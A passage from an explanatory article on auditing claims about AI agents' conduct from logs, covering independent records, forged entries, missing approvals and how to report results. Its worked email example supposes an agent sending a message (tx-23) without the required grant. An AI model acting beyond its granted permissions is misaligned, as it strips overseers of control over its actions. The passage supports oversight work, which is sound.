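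The independent records must be accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the email case, the firm's IT department supplies the gateway log and its identity team supplies the grant log. These logs are adequate for checking whether the team running the agent is hiding something. In a lawsuit against the firm, all three records come from the same party, so the auditor would need an outside record, such as one from the recipients' mail servers. An outside record can support the claim only if no email could have bypassed it.

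**The audited party never records an action it didn't take.** The finding of a violation depends on this assumption, though the impossibility argument doesn't. The gateway can identify only the shared account behind tx-23, so the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log. An employee who sent the email and could write to that log might have added the entry to blame the agent. The auditor should therefore find out who could have written the entry, even though people rarely invent evidence against themselves.

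### What one violation can settle

The operator's own log is much more useful for disproving a claim than for supporting one. Suppose the hospital claims that every prescription followed its dosing rules, which set a limit of 10 mg. One authentic record of a 50 mg prescription contradicts the claim, even if half the log is missing.

A missing approval is harder to prove than an excessive dose, because the approval might exist in a record that the auditor hasn't seen. If the staff-card system keeps a complete list of doctors' approvals and the list has none for the prescription, the auditor can report a violation. If part of the list is missing, the prescription is undecidable.

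The log can also support a claim limited to recorded events. If the auditor checks the payload of every prescription in the log and finds a matching approval for each, the evidence supports the claim that "every recorded prescription had a recorded approval". This claim is useful as long as the hospital keeps the word "recorded" when it publishes the result.

### Reporting the result

The audit report should state the exact claim, the verdict, who wrote each record and how the auditor obtained the keys and anchors. It should also give the size of the sample and any periods the auditor couldn't check. The integrity scale in *Auditable Agents*, which runs from no protection to signed records, isn't enough for this purpose because an operator can earn the top rating by signing its own log, even if no outside party holds an anchor.

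The most useful part of a report on an undecidable claim is the name of the record that would have settled it. In the email case, the firm should add an identifier to every email, have the gateway record which program sent it, and anchor the agent's log with an outside party. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering each email, which would prevent violations such as tx-23.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends reporting a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, because treating tx-31 as a violation would assume that the grant never existed. This is fair to an operator that suffers an accident, but losing the grant log can then produce a better verdict than keeping it. A customer can remove the incentive to lose records by agreeing in advance on a penalty for missing ones. The method is still untested, and the paper proposes trying it on logs with planted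 violations and deliberately deleted records.
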